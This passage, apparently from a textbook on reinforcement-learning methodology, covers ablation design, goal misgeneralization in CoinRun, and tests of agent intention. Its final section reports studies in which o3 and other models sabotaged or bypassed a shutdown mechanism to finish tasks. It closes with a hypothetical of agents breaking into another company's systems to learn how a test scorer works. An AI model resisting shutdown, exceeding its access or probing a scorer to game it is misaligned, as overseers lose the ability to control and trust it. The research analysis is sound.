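Researchers often decide which part to ablate after a quick screening. Suppose a designer trains ten agents, each missing a different part, and none of the parts affects the score. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the worst agent will on average score about 15 points below the mean. The designer would naturally investigate the part missing from that agent. If she then trains four more agents without it and keeps the screening run as the fifth, that run biases the average downward by about 3 points. Training five agents with new seeds and leaving out the screening run removes the bias.

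The choice of measure offers similar freedom. If a team records ten independent measures of a robot's gait, there is a 40% chance that at least one will change significantly when nothing real has changed. Krishnamachari advises choosing one primary measure before the experiment and reporting the secondary ones regardless of the results. But a measure chosen in advance can be a bad one. In a simulated swimming task, Henderson and colleagues found that an agent could earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, so its learning curve looked successful. A researcher who devises a better measure after watching the agents is doing useful work, but should test it on different agents.

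The choice of when to measure performance can change which algorithm looks better. Agarwal and colleagues report that CURL's published scores came from a protocol similar to taking the best evaluation instead of the final one. When they scored the older algorithm DER the same way, it scored far above CURL, although the published figures had put CURL ahead.

Stopping early can also produce false findings. If a researcher tests the results after each batch of seeds and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 8% with two looks and 14% with five. Discarding runs can distort the results more. When the standard deviation is 10, dropping the two worst of five runs raises the average by about 5.5 points. Doing this only for the full agent would create an effect as large as the one that takes 63 seeds per arm to detect. Henderson and colleagues noted that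 selecting the best runs for publication was not uncommon. Crashed runs also need to be reported, since the ablation may have caused the crash. Unfinished runs, like several of Verma's, cannot count as evidence for or against an effect.

### A memory that was mostly a clock

Researchers tend to look for an explanation when a result surprises them, and they can find one for most results. If removing a memory layer makes an agent worse, they can say that the agent needed to remember something, and if it makes the agent better, they can say that the memory was storing noise. A result gives little support to an explanation that could also have fit the opposite result.

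Reveron-Fonseca's study began with a result of this kind, from a pilot with three seeds. An agent with an LSTM learned to find the ball, and an agent without memory did not. On new maps, the LSTM agent was ahead by 17 to 42 percentage points for every seed. The natural explanation was that the LSTM helped by remembering what was out of view, since the agents saw only the nearby squares, but the LSTM agent also had a network about four times as large and could count steps. Counting steps could have helped in itself, because each episode ended after 32 steps and the reward shrank with time.

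Before training the agents for the main test, Reveron-Fonseca wrote down that it would support the memory explanation if the LSTM agent beat a memory-free agent by at least 15 points, with the memory-free agent having a network of the same size and access to the time step. He used 20 new seeds and 64 new maps, which he kept sealed until he had fixed the analysis. He used Holm's correction, which tests the smallest p-value against the strictest threshold and relaxes the threshold for each one after it. He counted a planned comparison he never ran, which made the correction stricter.

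The memory-free agent came within 3.3 points of the LSTM agent, so the prediction failed. The new agent had both a larger network and the time step, so this result alone doesn't show which was responsible. After looking at 46 of the first 80 runs, Reveron-Fonseca added an agent with the larger network but no time step, and labelled that comparison exploratory. The extra size brought no measurable benefit. In another exploratory comparison, the small network with the time step came within about 5 points of the LSTM agent. The planned test is therefore strong evidence against the original explanation on this task, while the case for the clock depends partly on comparisons he chose later. The clock explanation is still convincing because those comparisons agree with each other and a simple linear model could decode the time step from the LSTM's state.

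Exploratory ablations like these are harmless when the researcher reports them as exploratory, and they often lead people to the right explanation. They mislead when a paper presents them as a test that the explanation could have failed, even though the researcher devised the explanation to fit the result. The dispute over why grid-like units appear partly involves this problem.

### Predictions, fresh seeds and known effects

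Preregistration means recording the plan before the results exist. For an ablation, a useful plan specifies the arms, the primary measure, the number of seeds and the rule for stopping or excluding runs. It also specifies how large an effect the explanation predicts and which result would count against that explanation. Krishnamachari also recommends fixing the test conditions in advance and reporting all of them, including those where the method doesn't help. Preregistration does not remove confounds. If Reveron-Fonseca had preregistered only his pilot comparison, he would have confirmed a real gap and probably drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

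An explanation drawn from exploratory runs needs to be tested on new seeds, because it was made to fit the old runs. If a team notices after 20 ablations that removing one part makes robots shuffle, it can predict that result and train new full and ablated agents to test the prediction. A false finding has only a 5% chance of passing this second test, or 2.5% if the effect must also go in the predicted direction.

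A positive control is an ablation whose effect the researcher already knows. In the T-maze, for example, an agent that sees neither the pill nor the floor can only guess which arm to take. If its success rate doesn't fall to about half, something is wrong with the experiment. Perhaps the code fails to remove the input. Without this check, that bug would look like evidence that the input is unimportant. The known effect should also be about as large as the one being tested for, because an experiment that detects a large drop may still miss a difference of 5 points.

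Researchers can check the statistics separately by adding an artificial effect to real scores and seeing whether the analysis detects it. Agarwal and colleagues took two sets of runs from the same algorithm and raised the scores in one set by a fixed percentage. Using medians, they needed 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement. Researchers can also compare the full recipe with itself, as Colas and colleagues did. If that comparison often finds a difference, the experiment produces too many false positives.

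Reporting every arm takes almost no extra work once the runs exist, and it lets readers correct for multiple tests themselves. Running fresh seeds takes much more computing time. Reveron-Fonseca's 188 runs took about 30 hours on one laptop, but Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 GPU days. At that rate, running 63 seeds in each of two arms on the same games would take more than 25,000 GPU days.

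When training runs are limited, a researcher can test fewer parts with more seeds each. Sixty runs could detect effects of about 18 points if split across 12 arms with five seeds each, or about 7 points if split across two arms with 30 seeds each. A sensible compromise is to explore on a smaller task or with single runs, then use most of the runs to test one or two predictions written down beforehand. Test-time ablations of a single trained agent require no new training runs.

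### Ablations planned by language models

Language models can also propose ablations, and two benchmarks test how well. In *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025), models read 83 papers with everything after the method section removed and suggested ablations. A panel of language models compared the suggestions with the ablations the papers' authors had run. In a second task, the models looked for missing ablations in 350 conference submissions, and their answers were compared with the reviewers' requests. The best model tested, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the ablations on average across the two tasks, and about a third of its suggestions matched one. On a small set of papers, ten PhD students scored 0.66 on F1, which balances finding the right ablations against avoiding wrong ones, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.43.

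Models were better at suggesting what to remove than what to put in its place. When they proposed a modification, they often just varied a hyperparameter. This is a serious weakness for explaining behaviour, because the replacement often determines what an ablation can show. The answer key for the first task may include some ablations that the authors chose after seeing results, so a model could score well by reproducing those choices. The reviewers' requests help offset this. In a check of 50 submissions, the authors had accepted the suggested ablations in 41.

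Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ABGEN*, gave models an easier task by naming the part to ablate and asking only for the design. They drew 1,500 examples from 807 papers on language processing. Human experts rated a sample of the designs from 1 to 5 for importance, consistency with the original study and soundness. The best model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, averaged 4.11, compared with 4.80 for designs by human experts. Failed designs often ablated only a fraction of the named part or contradicted the study's own baseline. When a language model rated the designs instead, the gap between the best model and the human experts almost disappeared.

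After a researcher gave up to 50 words of critical feedback, the soundness of GPT-4o's failed designs rose from 2.0 to 4.6. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can predict an ablation's result or choose enough seeds to detect it.

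## Can an ablation show what the agent is aiming at?

An ablation with enough seeds and a fair comparison can show what changes an agent's behaviour, but people who ask why an agent behaves as it does often also want to know what it is trying to achieve. This was already hard to tell with the T-maze agents, because an agent that steers by the floor looks like one that is aiming for the pill as long as the two go together. In larger games, an agent can skilfully pursue the wrong goal.

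### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels of the platform game CoinRun. The coin was the only source of reward and was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged enemies and crossed obstacles, but they mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level.

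The paper calls this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them for something other than what its designers rewarded. An agent that gets stuck or moves aimlessly has lost its skills, which is a different failure.

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the result needs a baseline. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see it. Even the agents that had only found coins at the end missed somewhat less often than this estimate, so they may have been weakly attracted to the coin.

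Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used *CoinRun* to compare an agent trained in the same way with a script that randomly switches between three rightward moves. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and the script in 55.50%. With 50,000 test levels, the gap is too large to be chance. But a trained agent is better at avoiding enemies and lava, so it survives longer and runs into more coins, and the researchers think this could explain the gap. They also show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is visible behind the agent. The researchers use the paper to promote their company's algorithm, but this comparison doesn't depend on it.

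A better control tests the same agent with the coin visible and with it hidden, so skill at surviving cannot distort the comparison. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization*, when they replicated the experiment at DeepMind with ten seeds. Their agents earned almost the same reward in both conditions, so the coin had practically no effect on where they went. However, these agents had an internal memory and a different training algorithm, so Langosco and colleagues' agents may still have been slightly attracted to the coin.

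### Breaking the pairing during training

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the misgeneralization, and higher percentages reduced it further. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for agents to find it anywhere at test time. These are graded training ablations of the pairing between the coin and the end of the level. They show that the pairing was needed to produce agents that ignore the coin.

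Small departures from the pairing aren't always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained some agents to find cheese in the upper right corner and others to find it somewhere in a region around that corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions can fail to change what an agent learns. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that going to the corner and going to the cheese differ only in a share α of the training levels. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the others:

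shortfall in average return ≤ α

With α = 0.01, such a policy is within 0.01 of the best possible average, so training that stops at that margin could produce either policy. In the researchers' own grid mazes, ordinary training needed about 10% separating levels in two tasks and about 1% in another, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun does not apply to every task.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level θ and the return that the current policy gets there:

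G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the method trains it on those levels more often. It was then enough for 1% of levels to be of this kind, with the cheese in the corner in the rest. The most advanced version calculated the best possible return exactly and worked in all three tasks at every non-zero share of such levels tested, down to one in 100,000. Versions that estimated the best return from the agent's own attempts were less reliable, and in one task, one of them performed worse than ordinary training.

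Another of their results suggests that an agent may not have a single goal. They kept one arrangement of walls and moved the cheese to 122 different positions. As the share of separating levels rose, or the training method improved, agents reached the cheese in more of the positions. An agent partway through this progression reaches the cheese in some positions and misses it in others. A map of where it succeeds describes such an agent more accurately than either "it wants the cheese" or "it wants the corner".

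### More than one goal fits

Moving the coin shows that "get the coin" is a bad description of the original CoinRun agents. It doesn't show which description is right, because "move right", "reach the wall" and "get far from the start" all predict the same run to the end of the level.

Shah and colleagues give a small example of this problem from outside reinforcement learning. A program learns a traveller's preferences from her past choices of flight. It scores each flight by adding up its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, each multiplied by a weight. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, since she dislikes all three. The weights 1, −5 and 2 describe someone who likes expensive flights and night flights. Both sets predict the choice she made:

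| Flight | Score with her true weights | Score with the other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, no stops, night (chosen) | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

In her other recorded choice, she again took the only non-stop flight, as both sets of weights predict. A choice between two non-stop flights would distinguish the two sets. Suppose she could take a cheap day flight at cost 4 or an expensive night flight at cost 8. Her true weights score these at −4 and −11, so they predict the day flight, while the other weights score them at 4 and 10 and predict the night flight.

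The same reasoning applies to an agent's goals. If R is a candidate goal and τ the observed behaviour, then by Bayes' rule

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) · P(R)

Two goals that predict the same behaviour have the same P(τ | R), so their relative probability stays the same however many episodes the experimenter runs. It changes only when the experimenter finds a situation in which the goals predict different behaviour.

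Langosco and colleagues built several such situations. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, leaving out mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem). The agent was therefore guided more by colour than by shape, though it may have been avoiding red rather than seeking yellow. Giving it a choice between a yellow gem and a blue line would help to rule out that explanation.

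In another game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. This behaviour is hard to explain if the agent collected keys only to open chests.

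For CoinRun, the researchers tested whether the agent was aiming to "move right" or "move to the wall" by letting it pass through the end wall. It carried on through the wall all 114 times, which favours "move right". The critic, the part of the network that PPO trains to estimate the agent's return, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. Training had therefore given the critic and the policy different proxies for the coin, and an experimenter who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

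The agent's behaviour still fits both "move right" and "get far from the start". Starting the agent in the middle of a long level that extends in both directions would distinguish them. The agents that learned to find coins anywhere may have learned to end the episode instead of to get the coin, because touching the coin ends the episode. Adding an object that ends the episode without a reward would distinguish these goals. There will always be other candidate goals, but an experimenter can concentrate on those that would make the agent behave in importantly different ways where people intend to use it.

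### The cause of a behaviour and the reason for it

The reward for the coin caused the CoinRun agents to run right, because without it they would have had nothing to learn from. But once trained, they did not run right in order to get the coin. An outcome can produce a behaviour through past training without being what the agent is aiming at now. If the agent is aiming at the outcome, its behaviour should change when the outcome loses its value, or when the agent would get the outcome anyway.

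Psychologists use outcome devaluation to test whether behaviour depends on an outcome's current value. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported training rats to press a lever for one kind of food while giving them another kind for free. They then made one of the foods unpleasant by pairing it with illness, away from the lever. When they let the rats press the lever again, they delivered no food, so the rats could not learn anything new about what pressing brought. Rats pressed less if the illness had followed the food they used to earn than if it had followed the free food. Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing even when the food they used to earn had been paired with illness. Psychologists call this a habit, because the food had caused the rats to start pressing but they were no longer pressing to get it.

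To adapt this for a reinforcement learning agent, an experimenter could train it with two switches, each of which delivers a different object to another room. In separate sessions without switches, some of the agents then learn that object A now brings a penalty, and the rest learn the same about object B. The experimenter stops all further learning and returns the agents to the switches with deliveries turned off. The devaluation effect for switch A is

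(rate of pressing A after B lost its value) − (rate of pressing A after A lost its value)

If these rates are 70% and 20%, the effect is 50 percentage points. Comparing the two groups controls for general damage from the extra training. The objects are kept out of sight during the test because otherwise an agent that had learned to steer away from object A when it sees it would pass, even if it had never connected the switch with the object.

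An ordinary PPO policy would probably fail, because the separate sessions don't train it to respond differently to the switch. An agent that plans with a learned model, as MuZero does, could pass if its model represented both that the switch brings the object and that the object is now bad. If these predictions hold, the test would distinguish two agents that had behaved identically throughout training.

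An experiment by Shah and colleagues comes close to a devaluation test. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. Much like the rats with long training, the agent kept following, even as it collected penalties and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent received its past rewards as part of its observations, so it had the information it needed to notice that following no longer earned rewards.

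### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by what the agent would do if the outcome were going to happen anyway. For example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance and also destroys Alice's car. He would no longer want to start the fire if the insurance were certain to pay without one, but he would still start it for the insurance if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the payment but not to destroy the car.

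Let π be the policy that the agent follows, π̂ an alternative, U the agent's utility and Y a set of outcomes. The agent follows π in order to cause Y if

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

and Y contains nothing superfluous. The full definition also restricts the guarantee to the situations in which it is needed.

The definition uses sets because an agent can act for several reasons at once. Suppose an action carries a penalty of 12 and brings three benefits worth 10 each. If the agent is sure of getting one benefit whether or not it acts, acting still adds 20, so it acts as before. If it is sure of two, acting adds only 10, which is less than the penalty, so it no longer has reason to act. An experimenter who guaranteed one benefit at a time would wrongly conclude that none mattered, just as removing one part at a time can miss parts that can substitute for each other.

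An outsider rarely knows an agent's utility, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which tests whether the agent changes its policy when someone fixes the outcome. This ablation keeps the outcome but removes its dependence on the agent's action. Déletang and colleagues' door-and-key agents can serve as an example. When the door was already open, agent B still took the key almost every time, so opening the door was apparently not its reason for taking it. Agent A took the key about half as often as when the door was closed, so opening the door seems to have been a reason for taking it, but agent A still often took the key when it didn't need it.

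Ward and colleagues apply their test to CoinRun. The original agent still heads for the end of the level when the coin is directly in front of it, so they conclude that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Agents trained with coins in varied places do not travel to the end in this situation, and they conclude that these agents intended to get the coin. This second conclusion needs a further check, because touching the coin ends the episode in the standard game, so the agents may have had no chance to go on. An experimenter could switch off that rule and see whether they then continue to the end.

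The definition also leaves open how the agent adapts to the change. If the experimenter guarantees the coin's reward and trains new agents, they will have no incentive to run anywhere, so they will behave differently from the original agent. If retraining counts as adapting, even the agent that ignores coins would count as intending to get them. Retraining tests what caused the behaviour, so an experimenter who wants to test the agent's reasons has to keep its weights fixed and guarantee the outcome in a way the agent can observe.

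With a language model, a sentence in the prompt can do this. Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana at once, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. The apple is a useful control because it shows GPT-4 wasn't reacting to just any fruit.

Another of their examples shows how the behavioural test can mislead without such a control. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence may have drawn attention to what the text was about. That is likelier than the naive reading of the test, which is that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. One could check this by naming the explosive without saying that the user already knows how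 to make it. These examples are also single conversations, so they don't show how often GPT-4 would respond in the same way.

### Could a habit or a lookup table pass?

One objection is that a system with no goals could pass any of these tests. A lookup table that lists an action for every observation could contain the right entry for a moved coin, a devalued object and an open door. A thermostat switches off the heating if the room is already warm, so by the behavioural test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems. They prove that it agrees with their other definition, which is based on the agent's beliefs and utility, only if the agent makes the best choice under every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. They consider the behavioural definition more appropriate the closer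 a system comes to this ideal.

One reply is that the entries in a lookup table would have to come from training. Ten features with two values each give 1,024 combinations. If training covered 50 of them and the agent acts suitably in most of the others, stored responses to those 50 cannot explain its success. The experimenter should therefore test combinations that never occurred in training. An agent acting from habit can pass if the test resembles its training, as it would if the agent had practised with coins everywhere. It is much less likely to pass a devaluation test in which it has never used the switch since the object lost its value.

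One can also calculate which explanation fits better. A grid of 20 × 20 squares has 400 possible goal squares, so specifying one goal takes ln 400, or about 6.0, units of log probability. A table needs a separate entry for each square the agent crosses, and with four possible moves, each entry takes ln 4, or about 1.4 units. For a direct path of 15 squares, the table takes 20.8 units. If the goal determines every move along the path, specifying it takes fewer units than the table from the fifth square on.

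Langosco and colleagues made a more careful version of this comparison that allows for some random moves. They checked the method on several kinds of scripted path across a grid maze, not on trained agents.

| Scripted behaviour | Cost if it pursues a goal | Cost if it follows a table | Probability that it pursues a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
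| Goes to the place where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random until it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

In the middle row, the difference of 15.9 makes a goal about eight million times as likely as a table. The result depends partly on the researchers' decision to let the table use only the type of square ahead and the direction of the last move. They also say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

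This reply establishes that "it is heading for that square" can predict behaviour more simply than a list of responses, but not that the network represents the square or wants to get there. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that their definition of a goal requires neither. To find out whether something inside the network functions as a goal, an experimenter would have to alter it, as Banino and colleagues did with their agent's goal code.

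### Did the models want to survive?

The same questions arose in 2025 about language models that act as agents. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, and some other models did so less often. The models may have had a drive to preserve themselves, or they may have been trying to finish the task with unclear instructions about what took priority.

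Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) tested these explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro by changing the prompt and the timing of the shutdown, with 1,000 episodes per condition:

| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about the shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing it takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
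| Same, but also told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the task, original instructions | 100% |

The researchers counted anything other than immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, including handing in the answers early, so the first figure, 93%, is not a rate of sabotage. Whenever the model still failed to comply after the advance instruction, it had written that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. The clarified instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini in 500 episodes each, a useful check because the researchers had adjusted the wording while watching Gemini.

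Palisade's clarified prompts had reduced resistance to shutdown but not eliminated it. Google DeepMind tried those prompts in its environment and found them less effective than its own. A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, later repeated part of the work with o4-mini. The model bypassed the shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 with prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's. Zero cases in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

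The strongest criticism appeared in the discussion under Google DeepMind's post, where one critic argued that a model may recognise that staying on helps with almost any goal, yet obey a clear order to the contrary. Obeying the clarified prompt would then show only that the order outweighed this reasoning, which could still be present. One of the researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to finish a particular task differs from a general tendency to preserve oneself. He thought the first was enough to explain the results, though they did not rule out the second.

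The two sides disagree less than this suggests, since Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance largely to a drive to finish the task. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention helps describe this shared view. In one of their examples, a robot resists being switched off because it has to fetch coffee. It intends to avoid the shutdown because doing so is a step towards getting the coffee. A model can therefore intend to prevent its shutdown without valuing its survival for its own sake. Telling the model that the task no longer matters works like devaluation, and the resistance disappears.

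The condition that puts the shutdown after the task is better evidence against a survival drive than the clarified prompt. The model still faces shutdown, but shutting down no longer conflicts with finishing the task, and the prompt adds no instruction that could override such a drive. But the model may still comply only because it was told to shut down.

The test with the replacement model has a more serious weakness, because Google DeepMind added the threat of replacement only after clarifying the instructions, when compliance was already at 100%. A mild preference for survival could easily go unnoticed at that level. Adding the threat to the condition with 84% compliance would make the test more sensitive. If compliance then fell to 70%, the unfinished task would not explain the drop. Another test could keep the conflict but remove the shutdown, for example by telling the model that the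 next request will delete its unsent answers but leave it running. If the model resisted just as often, a threat to its existence would not be needed to explain the behaviour.

Investigators of a real incident usually start from records. Suppose some agents break into another company's computers during a security test, and their messages to each other suggest they wanted to find out how the test's scorer worked. Testing that motive would still require repeating the run with agents that already know how the scorer works.
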